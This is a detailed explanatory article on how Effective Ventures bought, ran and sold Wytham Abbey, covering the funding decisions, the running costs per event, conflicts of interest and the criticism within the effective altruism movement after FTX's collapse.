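# Wytham Abbey: how Effective Ventures bought, ran and sold a manor house near Oxford

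## Who proposed, paid for and owned the house

Wytham Abbey is a fifteenth-century manor house about three miles from Oxford. It has 27 bedrooms and a Grade I listing, England's highest grade for historic buildings, and its past visitors include Elizabeth I, Oliver Cromwell and Queen Victoria, according to The Guardian's *Abbey bought to be altruism retreat put on sale for 15m* (2024). The selling agents' later listing on OnTheMarket, *27 bedroom detached house for sale*, gives a floor area of about 27,000 square feet and grounds of about 23 acres. Effective Ventures, a charity based in Oxford, bought the house in April 2022 for just under £15 million to hold residential workshops there.

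Effective Ventures is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. They give to causes such as malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and reducing existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity. The Abbey project came from the movement's longtermist wing, which holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

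Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It recommends grants to Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, was another large donor to the movement at the time. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, seven months after the purchase. At that point, Effective Ventures held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales.

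### The two organisations called CEA

Much of the later argument was about the sentence "CEA bought a castle". Wytham Abbey is a manor house, not a castle, and at the time of the purchase the name Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) referred to two different things.

Jeff Kaufman's *CEA Disambiguation* (2022) explains how the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA) came to have two meanings. In 2011 effective altruists in Oxford had two main organisations: Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. They created the Centre for Effective Altruism as a legal entity to hold both. Over time, people within it also began to run conferences, support local groups and operate an online discussion site, the EA Forum, and this team called itself the Centre for Effective Altruism too. "CEA" could therefore mean either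 the team that ran the conferences or the charity that included 80,000 Hours.

The charity changed its legal name to Effective Ventures Foundation on 17 August 2022, four and a half months after it bought the house, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023). Its operations staff announced the change that September in *CEA Ops is now EV Ops*, explaining that the board wanted to avoid confusion with the team inside the charity that was also called CEA. Giving What We Can's *Announcement renaming of legal entity to Effective Ventures Foundation* gave donors a similar explanation. It said they might now see the new name when they gave, and that CEA would carry on as a "separate organisation" within the foundation. The team had its own leadership and brand, but it was legally part of the charity. Staff were still replacing the old name on web pages at the end of November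 2022, days before the purchase became a public controversy. The charity now goes by Effective Ventures, or EV, and CEA refers only to the team.

EV gave its projects what people in the movement call fiscal sponsorship. A new project needs a legal body to receive donations, and registering a charity takes time, so a founder with a willing donor asks an established charity to take the project in. The donor gives to that charity on condition that the money goes to the project. The charity employs the staff and holds any property, while a project director runs the daily work. EA Forum's *Effective Ventures* lists CEA, 80,000 Hours, the Forethought Foundation and EA Funds as projects with this arrangement. English law has no special category for it. A gift to one of the projects is legally a restricted donation to EV, and EV's trustees (its board members) must ensure that the money goes where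 the donor directed.

The Abbey was another project of this kind. It belonged to the same charity as CEA but had its own director and budget, and CEA's staff took no part in the decision to buy it.

### From proposal to purchase

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training and one of EV's trustees, developed the idea. He wanted a dedicated workshop venue near Oxford, modelled on specialist conference centres where he had attended unusually productive academic workshops. He raised the money and asked the other trustees for fiscal sponsorship, under which he would direct the funding to EV, and EV would buy the property and employ the staff.

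Open Philanthropy committed its funds in November 2021. EV had six trustees that winter: Cotton-Barratt, the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead, Tasha McCauley, and Claire Zabel, who was also the Open Philanthropy officer investigating the grant. The board accepted the project, and the purchase completed on 1 April 2022. A New Yorker profile of MacAskill that August wrongly dated the purchase to 2021, and some participants in the later debate repeated the date. The error may have arisen because Open Philanthropy committed the money in 2021.

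Effective Ventures Foundation recorded the house in its accounts at £14,976,340. Open Philanthropy listed its two grants as totalling £17.3 million, about $23.2 million, on a page last revised in June 2023, and Good Ventures later published the exact figure of £17,324,697. The grants exceeded the price of the building by roughly £2.3 million because they also covered renovation and running costs. Cotton-Barratt and his wife committed a small part of the cost themselves to show that they had "skin in the game", as Zabel put it. She did not give the amount.

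EV's accounts for the year to June 2022 show that it received £17 million restricted to Wytham Abbey. It spent £373,023 of this on the project's early costs and £14,976,340 on the house, and had £1,650,637 left at the year's end. Once the purchase was complete, EV's accountants moved the value of the house from restricted funds to a designated fund, on the ground that the charity had now met the donor's wishes. Trustees choose the purpose of a designated fund and can reassign the money.

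No FTX money went into the purchase. Shakeel Hashim, speaking for EV, stated that none of the money came from FTX or any affiliated person or organisation, and Cotton-Barratt confirmed that the grant had no connection with FTX. Their statements are consistent with the figures. FTX's foundation gave EV £1,478,708 in the year of the purchase, less than a tenth of the price of the house, while Open Philanthropy's grants exceeded the full price.

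### Why Open Philanthropy agreed

FTX did influence the decision indirectly. Zabel, who gave the fullest account of the funder's thinking after the purchase became public, began by saying that in November 2021 both Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic fund, had large sums to give. Work on existential risk appeared to have more money than good projects to spend it on. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, later agreed. In a passage that a reader quoted under EV's 2024 *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, he recalled that FTX's huge commitments had made resources look more abundant and had lowered Open Philanthropy's funding bar, the minimum expected good per pound it required of a project.

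Grantmakers, however, were scarce. Zabel's team wanted to give some influence over spending to experienced people outside the organisation who shared its long-run priorities but had different ideas about how to serve them. So it was experimenting with saying "yes" by default to requests that were ready to go, aimed at its core priorities and not enormously expensive. Cotton-Barratt's proposal arrived during this experiment. This largely explains why a purchase of this size met so little resistance, because the policy left it to doubters to make the case against.

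The case for buying the house rested on the value of in-person events. Zabel's programme judged grants by how many promising people per dollar they would lead into careers in its longtermist focus areas. Her team had surveyed about 200 people who were involved or interested in longtermist work, and many of them reported that in-person events had strongly influenced them, especially events where newcomers met people who already worked full-time in the field. This is reasonable support for paying for events, but weaker support for buying a house. The survey covered only people whom something had already drawn in, and their answers could not show whether the same events in a rented hotel would have worked as well.

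Zabel drew on experience to argue for owning a venue rather than renting one for each event. Open Philanthropy supported projects that together ran dozens of events a year, disproportionately in the San Francisco Bay Area and the UK, and the number was growing fast. Good venues booked up far in advance. Organisers sometimes discovered faults in rented venues only after guests had arrived, and they had to move a few events halfway through. They also spent time at each new venue learning the layout, finding suppliers and carrying equipment in and out. Renting near the movement's main centres often cost between $30,000 and $100,000 per event, and it was hard to attract busy professionals to cheaper venues further away.

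Open Philanthropy considered the likely net cost of the purchase rather than the full £15 million, because the house could be sold again. If a charity buys a building for £15 million and sells it some years later for £13 million, it loses £2 million, plus upkeep and fees, as well as the good the money could have done in the meantime. In return, it saves the rent it would have paid to hold its events elsewhere. Reasoning along these lines, Zabel's team modelled the financial stakes as in the "low millions". At the hire prices she quoted, a net cost of $3 million would equal the rent for between 30 and 100 events, which a busy venue could plausibly host within a few years. This lower figure made the grant look small enough for the default "yes".

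The estimate depends on the resale value. Zabel wrote that a net financial loss would not have surprised her team, but that losing most of the investment seemed unlikely. EV sold the house for about £6 million, some £9 million less than it had paid. The estimate could easily have been wrong even if the house had kept its value. One reader of the 2024 *Announcement* cited a rough benchmark that owning a property costs 5% of its value a year, all in. For the Abbey, that comes to about £750,000 a year, or £3 million over four years. Zabel acknowledged that for a similar request after FTX's collapse, her team would want to model the effective cost in more detail and settle plans and forecasts for the venue's use beforehand. She did not know whether Open Philanthropy would make the same grant again.

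Her team had doubts at the time, and told Cotton-Barratt that it was uncertain. It disagreed internally about the amount and structure of the funding. Zabel listed four worries:

- Cotton-Barratt was driving the project forward but did not want to be the main person overseeing the property and its events in the years to come.
- Refurbishing and maintaining the house might take much more time and money than he forecast.
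- The process might be moving too fast, without enough investigation of the building's condition and value, and a better opportunity might turn up later.
- Nobody had perhaps worked out carefully enough how many events, and of what kind, the venue would host, or how many of them it would suit.

A survey, a budget and a business plan could have reduced the uncertainty about three of these questions before the purchase. Open Philanthropy chose to go ahead while keeping the option to withdraw later.

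Zabel told Cotton-Barratt that Open Philanthropy would want to check how much the venue was being used, assess the value of that use by its normal measures, and discuss selling if things were not going well. According to the published grant description, Open Philanthropy would review the results with EV, and if the venue proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, the proceeds of a sale would support EV's operations. Zabel added that this income would replace some of the grants EV would otherwise have received from Open Philanthropy and others, so Open Philanthropy would indirectly recover part of what it spent.

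Berger described a firmer understanding, in which the two organisations had agreed in advance that Open Philanthropy would ask EV to sell if the venue was not cost-effective enough. Neither version gave Open Philanthropy the power to force a sale. But EV depended on the funder for much of its income, so it had reason to think hard before refusing such a request.

### Who was responsible

When the purchase drew wide attention in December 2022, its critics disagreed about whom to blame. Cotton-Barratt argued that EV had made only one substantive decision, which was to sponsor the project. EV was then given money on the condition that it buy the house, and it did so; he argued that doing anything else would have been "wild". He considered even the decision to sponsor modest, because the board had agreed to host a project that would probably have gone ahead through another legal vehicle, and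 had not chosen a manor house over some other use of its own funds.

Others concluded that responsibility lay with Cotton-Barratt and his funder. They argued that a fiscal sponsor supplies legal and administrative services and should check only that a project meets some minimal standard. If it judged every project as a grantmaker would, they said, small organisations would constantly fear losing their sponsor over a disagreement.

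Critics replied that EV had been free to refuse. It took the money, held the title and employed the staff, and Cotton-Barratt was a member of its board. The critics were right about the law, because the Charity Commission holds trustees responsible for governing their charity. It expects them to inform themselves sufficiently and weigh all relevant factors when they make a decision, and makes no exception for money that a donor has earmarked. In their annual report, EV's trustees listed "purchasing the building" among the project's objectives for the year and counted it as achieved, rather than describing themselves as a mere conduit.

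Cotton-Barratt's claim about the alternative is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy had committed its money months before completion, and a donor that willing could probably have found or created another owner. If so, £15 million would not have gone to other charities had EV refused, but EV, which also included CEA and Giving What We Can, would not have owned the house.

The argument from obligation explains why EV bought the house, but not why EV kept it. One participant in the 2022 debate pointed out that if the charity was free to resell, keeping the building was a new decision every day. The accounts show that it was free to resell, because the restriction ended with the purchase and the trustees then held the Abbey in a fund that they controlled. Few people could have known this in December 2022, because EV did not file those accounts until 6 October 2023, 159 days late, according to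 the Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns*.

A contributor to the discussion of Kaufman's history proposed a division of responsibility that fits these facts well. Anyone who thought the purchase a bad use of money could blame Cotton-Barratt for driving it, the other trustees for accepting the project, and Open Philanthropy for funding it. They had much less reason, the contributor argued, to think worse of the people who ran CEA or 80,000 Hours, who were independent more in the way a chief executive is than a department head. Others in the discussion were not satisfied, because the projects shared one board, which could dismiss their leaders, and a complaint about any of them ended up with the same five or six people.

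The old name made this distinction hard to explain. In April 2022 it was true of the legal entity that "the Centre for Effective Altruism bought a manor house", but most people who heard this thought of the team that ran the movement's conferences. Zabel recalled that Open Philanthropy had seen the Abbey mainly as a resource for people working on existential risk. She wrote that it had not thought enough about how sponsorship by a charity then called CEA would make the house sound like a project of effective altruism as a whole.

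## The case for a workshop venue, and what the venue did

Zabel had mostly compared buying a venue with renting one. Cotton-Barratt, who defended the project publicly in December 2022, hoped instead that the house would lead people to hold workshops they would otherwise never have organised. He treated any saving on rent as a side benefit.

### Cotton-Barratt's argument

His defence comes down to four claims:

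1. Specialist residential centres host unusually good workshops.
2. Researchers want to spend their time on ideas rather than on event logistics, so a centre that handles the logistics makes workshops much easier to hold.
3. Research into what matters most to do in the world would gain from more workshops of this kind.
4. A house near Oxford, where many people already did such research, would cause more of them to happen.

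He based the first claim on his own experience. The best workshops he attended as a doctoral student were at Oberwolfach, a mathematics research centre funded by the German government. He later went to a very productive workshop at the Brocher Foundation on the ethics of measuring the global burden of disease. He thought the immersive setting at both places helped people explore new ideas instead of showing off results, and researchers in other fields had told him much the same. Open Philanthropy described the Abbey as modelled on venues funded by the Brocher and Rockefeller foundations.

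An academic who had been to about 70 conferences supported him in the online debate, and added that beautiful old buildings attract busy people and make them take conversations more seriously. All of this testimony comes from people who enjoyed the venues, and it doesn't separate the effect of the venue from that of the guest list. A workshop of carefully chosen mathematicians would probably go well in a hotel too. Another participant objected that the movement's important ideas had come from common sense or field trials, not from conference centres. This objection is stronger against a venue for global health research than against one for existential risk, where nobody can run a trial.

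More evidence supports the claim about logistics. Zabel had described the same burden from the funder's side, and someone who had organised events in Oxford wrote that good venues were often booked a year ahead, so some events never took place.

Cotton-Barratt left the workshops' topics fairly open. He saw an important cluster of ideas developing around the question of what is most important to do. That reasoning might lead people to effective altruism, or to reducing existential risk, but he wanted the venue to focus on the questions rather than the answers. He also planned to experiment with different types of event.

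He wrote that, by his calculations, the house would be somewhere between "moderately money-saving" and "mildly money-spending" compared with renting venues for events that would happen anyway. The result depended on how much people used the house, which he could not predict well before it opened. Like Zabel, he also counted on recovering much of the price through a resale.

He never put a figure on the value of an extra workshop, the benefit that mattered most to him. One critic pointed out that he could have written almost the same defence of a house costing £1.5 million or £150 million. The critic was right, because the argument gives a reason to want a venue but no way to tell how much to pay for it.

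### Three houses

Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues looked at many properties online. They found three for sale that had at least 20 bedrooms and were within about 50 minutes of Oxford, and they visited all three. All were country houses, which owners in England often turn into event venues. The Abbey cost just under £15 million, and the other two cost about £6 million and £9 million.

Both cheaper houses needed much more work before use. He expected this to add millions of pounds to the cost and probably years of delay, and EV might not have recovered the money on resale, since a buyer might not want the same alterations. The houses were also smaller, at roughly 20,000 square feet each against the Abbey's 27,000. Each had only one large room, which would have had to hold both meals and workshop sessions and could fit perhaps 40 people at most. An extension might have solved this, but he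 could not be sure of getting planning permission. The Abbey had several common rooms that could each hold more than 40 people, and it was easier to reach.

These are sensible reasons, but they do not show that the Abbey was the cheapest option once renovation was included. The £6 million house would have needed nearly £9 million of work to cost as much as the Abbey. If the work had come to £3 million or £4 million, EV would have paid about £5 million more for the Abbey to open sooner and have better rooms. Whether that was worth it depended on how many events would use those rooms in the first few years, and he had no good data on that.

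Some critics thought the search was too narrow. One suggested a plain building in Luton, Milton Keynes or Stevenage, which would have cost a fraction of the price. Cotton-Barratt wanted easy access to Oxford's researchers, and he had found that prices did not fall much until the journey from Oxford and London became considerably longer.

Two American examples give his view some support. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, had a venue a couple of hours from Berkeley. According to a participant in the debate who knew the venue, organisers used it only for events of four or five days because of the journey, and Berkeley researchers found it hard to drop in for a session. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that works on risks from AI, spent a year looking through tens of thousands of American properties for a site of its own and gave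 up without finding one it was happy with. A shortlist of three may therefore reflect a shortage of suitable properties rather than a careless search.

His account compares only houses that were for sale. Leasing a large house for a year or two, if one was available, would have shown how much demand there was before anyone committed £15 million.

### Fixed cost per event

A venue's owner pays for the building whether or not anyone is using it, so the cost per event depends heavily on the number of events. Under the 5% rule of thumb, the Abbey would cost £750,000 a year, or £37,500 per event if there were 20. That is about $50,000 at the rate Open Philanthropy used for its grants, about $1.34 to the pound. The forum commenter who proposed this calculation in 2024 gave $32,500, apparently because of a division error, and used dollars although the price was in pounds.

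| Events a year | Fixed cost per event | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | £75,000 | $100,000 |
| 20 | £37,500 | $50,000 |
| 30 | £25,000 | $33,000 |
| 40 | £18,750 | $25,000 |

On this rule, the Abbey would need to host about 10 events a year to match the most expensive rented venues in Zabel's range, at $100,000 an event, and about 34 to match the cheapest, at $30,000. Twenty events a year would put its cost per event within her range, which fits Cotton-Barratt's description of a project that might save a little money or cost a little. The commenter guessed that the alternative, four nights' accommodation in Oxford for 25 people, might cost about $20,000. Even 40 events a year would not quite bring the Abbey's cost per event that low, although his figure leaves out meeting rooms.

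The calculation leaves out the length of events, the number of people who attend, and the cost of food and event staff. The commenter himself doubted that the 5% rule would apply to a property like this one, and a fifteenth-century listed building probably costs more to maintain than an ordinary house. The calculation also leaves out some benefits, including the time organisers save and the income from hiring the house to outsiders when it would otherwise stand empty.

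It also treats all events alike, but the house saves rent only on events that would have happened anyway. Suppose that 12 of the 20 events would otherwise have gone to venues costing $65,000 each, or about £48,500. The house saves £582,000 on those, and the remaining £168,000 of its annual cost pays for the other eight, at £21,000 each. That is a good price for an excellent workshop, but not for one that few people would have missed. Cotton-Barratt counted causing new events as success, but as the share of new events rose, the Abbey would save less rent and its value would depend more on how good those events were.

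### Running the house

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* lists repairs to the electrical, heating, fire safety and drainage systems in the project's first full year, and a successful planning application to change the building's use. The project hired a project manager, a house manager, a chef and a member of staff for event operations, built a website and drew on a network of advisers. Cotton-Barratt had intended to announce the venue once it was ready to take applications from outside organisers, but the public controversy came first.

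The Abbey was more usable than the two cheaper houses, but less ready than a working conference centre would have been. The trustees still planned to improve the heating and were looking into conservation grants for the roof.

Events continued during the repairs. The trustees counted about 30 educational workshops and conferences in the year to June 2023, and aimed for about 40 the next year. The house hosted about 20, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024*. EV decided in March 2024 to wind the project down and planned to end operations after April. Even allowing for the shorter year, 20 events in ten months is a rate of about 24 a year, well below the target and below the previous year's total.

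The Guardian's 2024 article on the sale put the number of events at a "handful". The figures in EV's annual reports suggest at least 50 over two years, but these are EV's own rounded counts, and the auditors did not verify them. Auditors read this part of an annual report only for inconsistencies with the accounts and with what they learned during the audit. Neither report lists the events or gives their length or attendance, so a weekend for 15 people may count the same as a week for 40. Many events were probably private, which may be why the Guardian found few of them.

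One of the private events was on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In 2023 the research group ACS (Alignment of Complex Systems) held a retreat for alignment researchers and specialists in active inference, a neuroscience theory that creatures act to keep their predictions about the world accurate. The two communities had little contact, and the retreat was meant to create more. One of its organisers later wrote that it had attracted some of the best people from both sides and had been valuable for the research he cared about. He added that being near Oxford had helped a great deal. This is close to what Cotton-Barratt had hoped for. The organiser disclosed that he led a group funded by Open Philanthropy and had friends on every side of the dispute about the house.

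EV and two of its other projects covered a small part of the Abbey's running costs in the year to June 2024. GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, and Longview, which advises philanthropists, transferred £13,500 between them to the Abbey's fund, and EV added £17,000 from its unrestricted money.

### What the events cost

Effective Ventures recorded £1,993,631 of spending from its Wytham Abbey funds in the year to June 2023, and £1,115,313 in the following year. That is about £66,000 per event in the first year and £56,000 in the second. Both annual totals are well above the £750,000 that the 5% rule predicts.

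The totals include the project's staff and probably a share of EV's central costs, as well as the building. They also include depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost of an asset over its life. EV writes off its freehold buildings over 100 years, which for the Abbey comes to about £150,000 a year. Without depreciation, the figures fall to about £61,000 and £48,000 an event. The first year's repairs were largely one-off, so the second year is a better guide to normal running costs.

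Oxford's colleges let rooms to conferences, so their prices offer a local comparison. The person who had organised events in the city used a college's 2020 price list to estimate a cost of about £4,500 a day for 30 people, including bedrooms, meals and lecture rooms, or £6,000 for 40. Five days for 40 people would cost £30,000. He thought the extra days needed to set up a rented venue and restore it afterwards could add 20–40%, for a total of £36,000 to £42,000. Prices rose after 2020, so the gap between a college and the Abbey's £48,000 may have been small for an event of that size. For a shorter or smaller event, a college would have been much cheaper.

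None of these figures includes what the purchase money could have earned elsewhere. One critic in 2022 assumed that £15 million in the stock market would return about £1 million a year. If that replaces depreciation, the cost is more than £90,000 an event in both years. With a more cautious return of 4%, it is about £80,000.

Most of the problem was that the house stood empty too often. If every event had lasted five days, 30 of them would have filled 150 days, or about 41% of the year. Supporters of the purchase had much heavier use in mind. Lightcone Infrastructure, which provides workspaces and venues for the movement in Berkeley, kept a smaller retreat house occupied about 75% of the time, and one commenter thought that anything above 50% would make the Abbey far better than break-even. If the team had reached its target of 40 events with the same total spending as in the year to June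 2024, each would have cost about £28,000. In practice, extra events would have required more food and staff time, but heating and roof costs would have stayed the same.

### Cotton-Barratt's later view

When EV announced in 2024 that it would sell the abbey, Cotton-Barratt wrote that he had underestimated what staffing and maintenance would cost. This was one of the worries Zabel's team had raised before the purchase. He was still unsure whether the project could have run on a "shoestring", with fewer staff and less spent on the building.

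He had also hoped for somewhat more "really excellent events", though he was glad that many of the events had happened and felt great about several. He thought some of the largest benefits might have come from very valuable workshops that would not have taken place without the house. He accepted that this was hard to measure and that people could therefore reasonably disagree about the project's value.

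Even so, he was not convinced that closing was right. The team had been improving its processes and getting better at finding and supporting strong workshop directors, and he expected the community that used the house to keep growing. His best guess was that continued funding might have looked unwise in 2026 but quite wise by the early 2030s. He said that he could easily be wrong, that a funder might reasonably use a different standard, and that the pace of AI development made any forecast over that period harder.

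Nobody can now check that forecast. The number of events fell in the second year instead of rising, but he had mainly hoped that their quality would improve, which the number does little to measure. He conceded that the case for the venue had weakened since 2022, when he had thought it was clearly a good idea.

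## Criticism after the collapse of FTX, and the replies

### How the purchase became known

Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism*, the New Yorker's August 2022 profile of MacAskill, mentioned in passing that the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought "a palatial estate near Oxford". Lewis-Kraus took the purchase as a sign that the movement was spending more of its money on itself. Few members of the movement seem to have noticed the mention. Jeroen Willems, an EA Forum user, had read the article but skimmed past that line.

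In early December, about three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, posted about the house on Twitter. Willems saw the tweet, asked on the forum why CEA had bought the property, and said he had felt shocked, angry and upset. Cotton-Barratt and Zabel replied with their accounts of the project. Willems later withdrew much of his original judgement. He said that he had written quickly and judged prematurely, that he should have contacted EV first, and that he no longer had a strong opinion on the purchase.

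The collapse of FTX had already given people reasons to doubt the movement's leaders. In *Thoughts on Wytham Abbey*, a commentary for Christian readers, Vesa Hautala argued that the collapse made the publicity about the house much worse, and that trouble on this scale would have been hard to predict when EV bought it.

Some outside critics measured the price in lives. *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, in The New Atlantis, converted £15 million into 3,458 lives that malaria prevention could have saved, or about £4,340 a life. That treats the whole price as lost, but EV lost about £9 million on the building, which comes to about 2,100 lives at the same rate. The grant came from a longtermist programme, so the money would probably not have gone to malaria charities, although the same donors support both kinds of work.

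### Missing figures

The critic who said that Cotton-Barratt's defence would also have worked for a house at a tenth or ten times the price was still asking for numbers in January 2023. That month, the forum writer nikos (2023) agreed with him in *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, arguing that EV could have ended a long and futile discussion by publishing its calculations if they held up, and that people needed to know if they didn't.

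Jan Kulveit, who led an organisation sponsoring a similar venue near Prague, thought anyone could check the decision with a few searches and a quick calculation. In late 2021, funders had committed billions of dollars to reducing existential risk, and fewer than a thousand people worked on it. Events had a good record of helping the field. If the house would cost only a few million pounds after resale, he thought it made sense to spend that money to save the time of people who were in short supply.

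Another forum user, Larks, wrote that a conference venue for £150,000 would have been an amazing bargain and an equivalent one for £150 million would have been a rip-off. This is true, but it only shows that EV could check whether the seller was overcharging, not that a venue of this kind was worth £15 million to the people who would use it.

One critic estimated that £15 million invested in the stock market would fund five full-time researchers in perpetuity, and that they would produce more than any number of conferences. Defenders replied that the field lacked suitable researchers and people to supervise them, not money to pay them. That was a good answer in November 2021, when money seemed plentiful, but a weaker one a year later, after FTX's promised funding had disappeared.

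In the December discussion, a member of Lightcone's team gave the kind of short calculation that critics wanted for Wytham Abbey, explaining why Lightcone had bought the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley. Lightcone had been paying about $1.5 million a year for 14,000 square feet of office space. It borrowed $20 million at 5% to buy and renovate the inn. Interest came to $1 million a year, and it expected to spend about $500,000 more on utilities and upkeep. For the same annual cost, it would have 21,000 square feet indoors and could put guests up overnight. The writer thought it was less obvious that the sums worked for Wytham Abbey, but found it plausible.

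One defender expected EV to get back at least half its money when it resold the Abbey, even in the very worst market. In the same discussion, a critic posting as moonjurassic warned that luxury houses were harder to sell and might find no buyer at the original price. EV got back about 40% of its money. After the sale, a comment in *Guy Raveh's quick takes* argued that the most confident defenders had understood the property market and the running costs less well than many of the critics.

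### The lack of an announcement

EV made no formal announcement when it bought the house. Cotton-Barratt disliked hype and had felt it would be "a bit gauche" to post before the venue was open to applications. Eight months after the purchase, Open Philanthropy had not listed the grant either. Zabel said it normally aimed to publish grants within three months of the first payment but was working through a backlog.

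Some people outside the two organisations knew about the plan. One defender of the purchase, who had never worked for CEA, had discussed it with a couple of people months beforehand and thought it a good idea. This suggests that nobody was trying very hard to hide it, but that did little to reassure members who learned of it from a hostile tweet.

David Manheim, replying to nikos, thought critics were asking for more than anyone else provides. Banks and public companies report some things quarterly, and charities usually report once a year. He considered CEA and Open Philanthropy unusually open by that standard, because senior staff also answered questions in public. In response, nikos said that not every grant needed a prompt explanation, but this one plainly did.

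Willems (2022), in *The case for transparent spending*, proposed that organisations in the movement publicly explain any spending above a threshold of perhaps $500,000 or £1 million. They would set out the costs, benefits and alternatives in plain language, preferably within a fixed period such as a month. He acknowledged that organisations might keep grants just below the threshold, and that people with unusual projects would face more bad-faith criticism. He also thought the case for his proposal was weaker when the money came from one or two donors instead of many small ones.

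Another participant counted 399 Open Philanthropy grants of at least $1 million, but only 44 of at least $10 million. With a $10 million threshold, Open Philanthropy would therefore have avoided most of the writing and still covered the Abbey.

Defenders also objected that EV could have lost the house if it had held a public debate before the purchase, since sellers do not wait for charities to consult their supporters. But EV could have explained the purchase on the day it was completed. Kulveit guessed that a fanfare before FTX's collapse would have led to even worse publicity. Others who liked the project disagreed, including Peter Hartree, who called the silence "a significant unforced error". A plain statement in April 2022 would probably not have prevented the mockery, but it would have given members a way to answer it.

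### Zabel's two roles

Zabel had joined EV's board in July 2019, so when she investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, she was assessing a fellow trustee's proposal to fund a charity she helped govern.

A charity director with 12 years in the sector said he was astounded, having never come across such an arrangement while submitting at least 200 funding bids. He said Open Philanthropy could have avoided the conflict by giving the investigation to someone else, but he did not accuse Zabel of acting in bad faith or making the wrong decision. He saw the arrangement as part of a pattern in which a small group of people sat on several boards and approved large payments to one another's organisations.

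Zabel replied that large funders often take seats on the boards of organisations they support. She said she had joined partly because each role would help her do the other, including when she investigated grants to EV. The leaders of both organisations knew she held both roles, and EV did not pay her. Other defenders compared her to an investor who joins a company's board to monitor the investment. On this view, what she learned at EV made her a better judge of its proposals, and handing the investigation to a colleague would have wasted that knowledge.

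The most careful defence came from a commenter who accepted that a conflict existed but thought it fairly mild. He argued that Open Philanthropy could reasonably waive it, because Zabel had no personal interest in the result and sat on the board more or less as the funder's representative. But he said that Open Philanthropy should have disclosed her dual role from the start, and that with this much money at stake the donor needed to know about it.

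It is unclear whether the donor, Moskovitz, approved Zabel's dual role. In the discussion under nikos's article, Guy Raveh wrote that Moskovitz learned only after the public row that Open Philanthropy had paid for the house. Another participant thought Moskovitz might have been told earlier and forgotten. If Raveh was right, Moskovitz could not have approved Zabel's dual role in this particular grant.

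English charity law also makes it awkward to describe Zabel as the funder's representative, because the Charity Commission says trustees must act "only in the interests of the charity". EV needed someone to ask whether it should take on an expensive old building, while Open Philanthropy needed someone to ask whether the venue was worth the money. These interests overlapped but were not the same, and Zabel had a duty to both organisations. She gained nothing personally, so there is little reason to suspect corruption. The arrangement still left Open Philanthropy without an independent investigator on one of its larger grants, although other people there had to approve her recommendation.

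### Luxury

Effective altruists had spent years telling donors to compare charities by how much good they do per pound, and critics found it hard to reconcile this advice with buying a manor house. One of the most common worries was that people can easily persuade themselves that spending on their own comfort makes them more productive and so benefits the world. Critics did not necessarily think that anyone was lying. One critic said that the movement was now using the same reasoning as every heart-warming but ineffective charity, by claiming important benefits that can never be measured.

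The Oxford Clarion's *The life and death of Oxford's 'effective altruism' dream* suggested a further temptation by asking whether EV would raise more money from technology leaders over coffee in an office block or over dinner at Wytham Abbey. The argument that a grander setting brings in more donations can be used to justify almost any luxury, though Cotton-Barratt had not defended the house as a place to entertain donors.

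On the forum, moonjurassic argued that a plain venue would have been better as well as cheaper, because it would put off people who were attracted by the money. Moonjurassic's example was Building 20 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a basic structure famous for the discoveries made there. As a test, moonjurassic suggested that EV should have preferred any venue within 30 km of Oxford that was at least as large as the Abbey, half the price and half as luxurious. Neither of the cheaper houses that Cotton-Barratt visited would have passed, since both were smaller.

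The house was also less luxurious than it looked. The writer Gwern Branwen, who stayed there for two or three days in spring 2023 for an AI workshop, described it as a big, empty, cold stone box, about as comfortable as a student hostel. Most of the furniture had gone, several wings were closed, and guests got lost looking for the bathroom. He pointed out that the turreted building in the widely shared aerial photograph was the parish church next door. His account counters the charge that people at the workshops were living in luxury, but it does not help justify the price, because much of what EV had paid for was unusable.

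Kulveit offered a different reply in 2024, observing that almost nobody in the movement drew criticism for renting venues, even when they cost more per day or per person. The response to Lightcone's inn supports his point. With renovation, the inn cost about as much as the Abbey, yet people in the 2022 argument mostly cited it as a reassuring precedent. The Abbey's spending per event was also within Zabel's range for rented venues, though that excludes the loss on the building. Critics were reacting partly to the kind of building it was. But the comparison is also a reason to look harder at what the movement was paying in rent.

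Hautala thought self-serving spending was a real danger, but that people could reasonably disagree about whether this purchase was an example of it. He admitted that he was somewhat uncomfortable with the purchase, and also with not being more uncomfortable.

### Appearances

Cotton-Barratt had felt "a little nervous" about how the house would look. He decided it was better to be guided by what he thought was good than by what he thought looked good, and that he would be happy to defend the decision.

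Many critics answered that reputation has consequences too. One argued that if bad press made one billionaire even 0.1% less likely to support the movement, the expected loss would outweigh anything the house could save. A defender replied that another billionaire might admire a movement that ignored its image. He thought such guesses were easy to invent in either direction, and that people who want to be liked tend to favour the ones that justify caution.

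Someone then asked the critics to imagine that CEA had turned down a venue that would save money, and had paid more to hire conference halls, because owning a country house would look bad. One critic said he would think better of the organisation for it. A defender said he would probably stop working with effective altruists if they usually reasoned that way.

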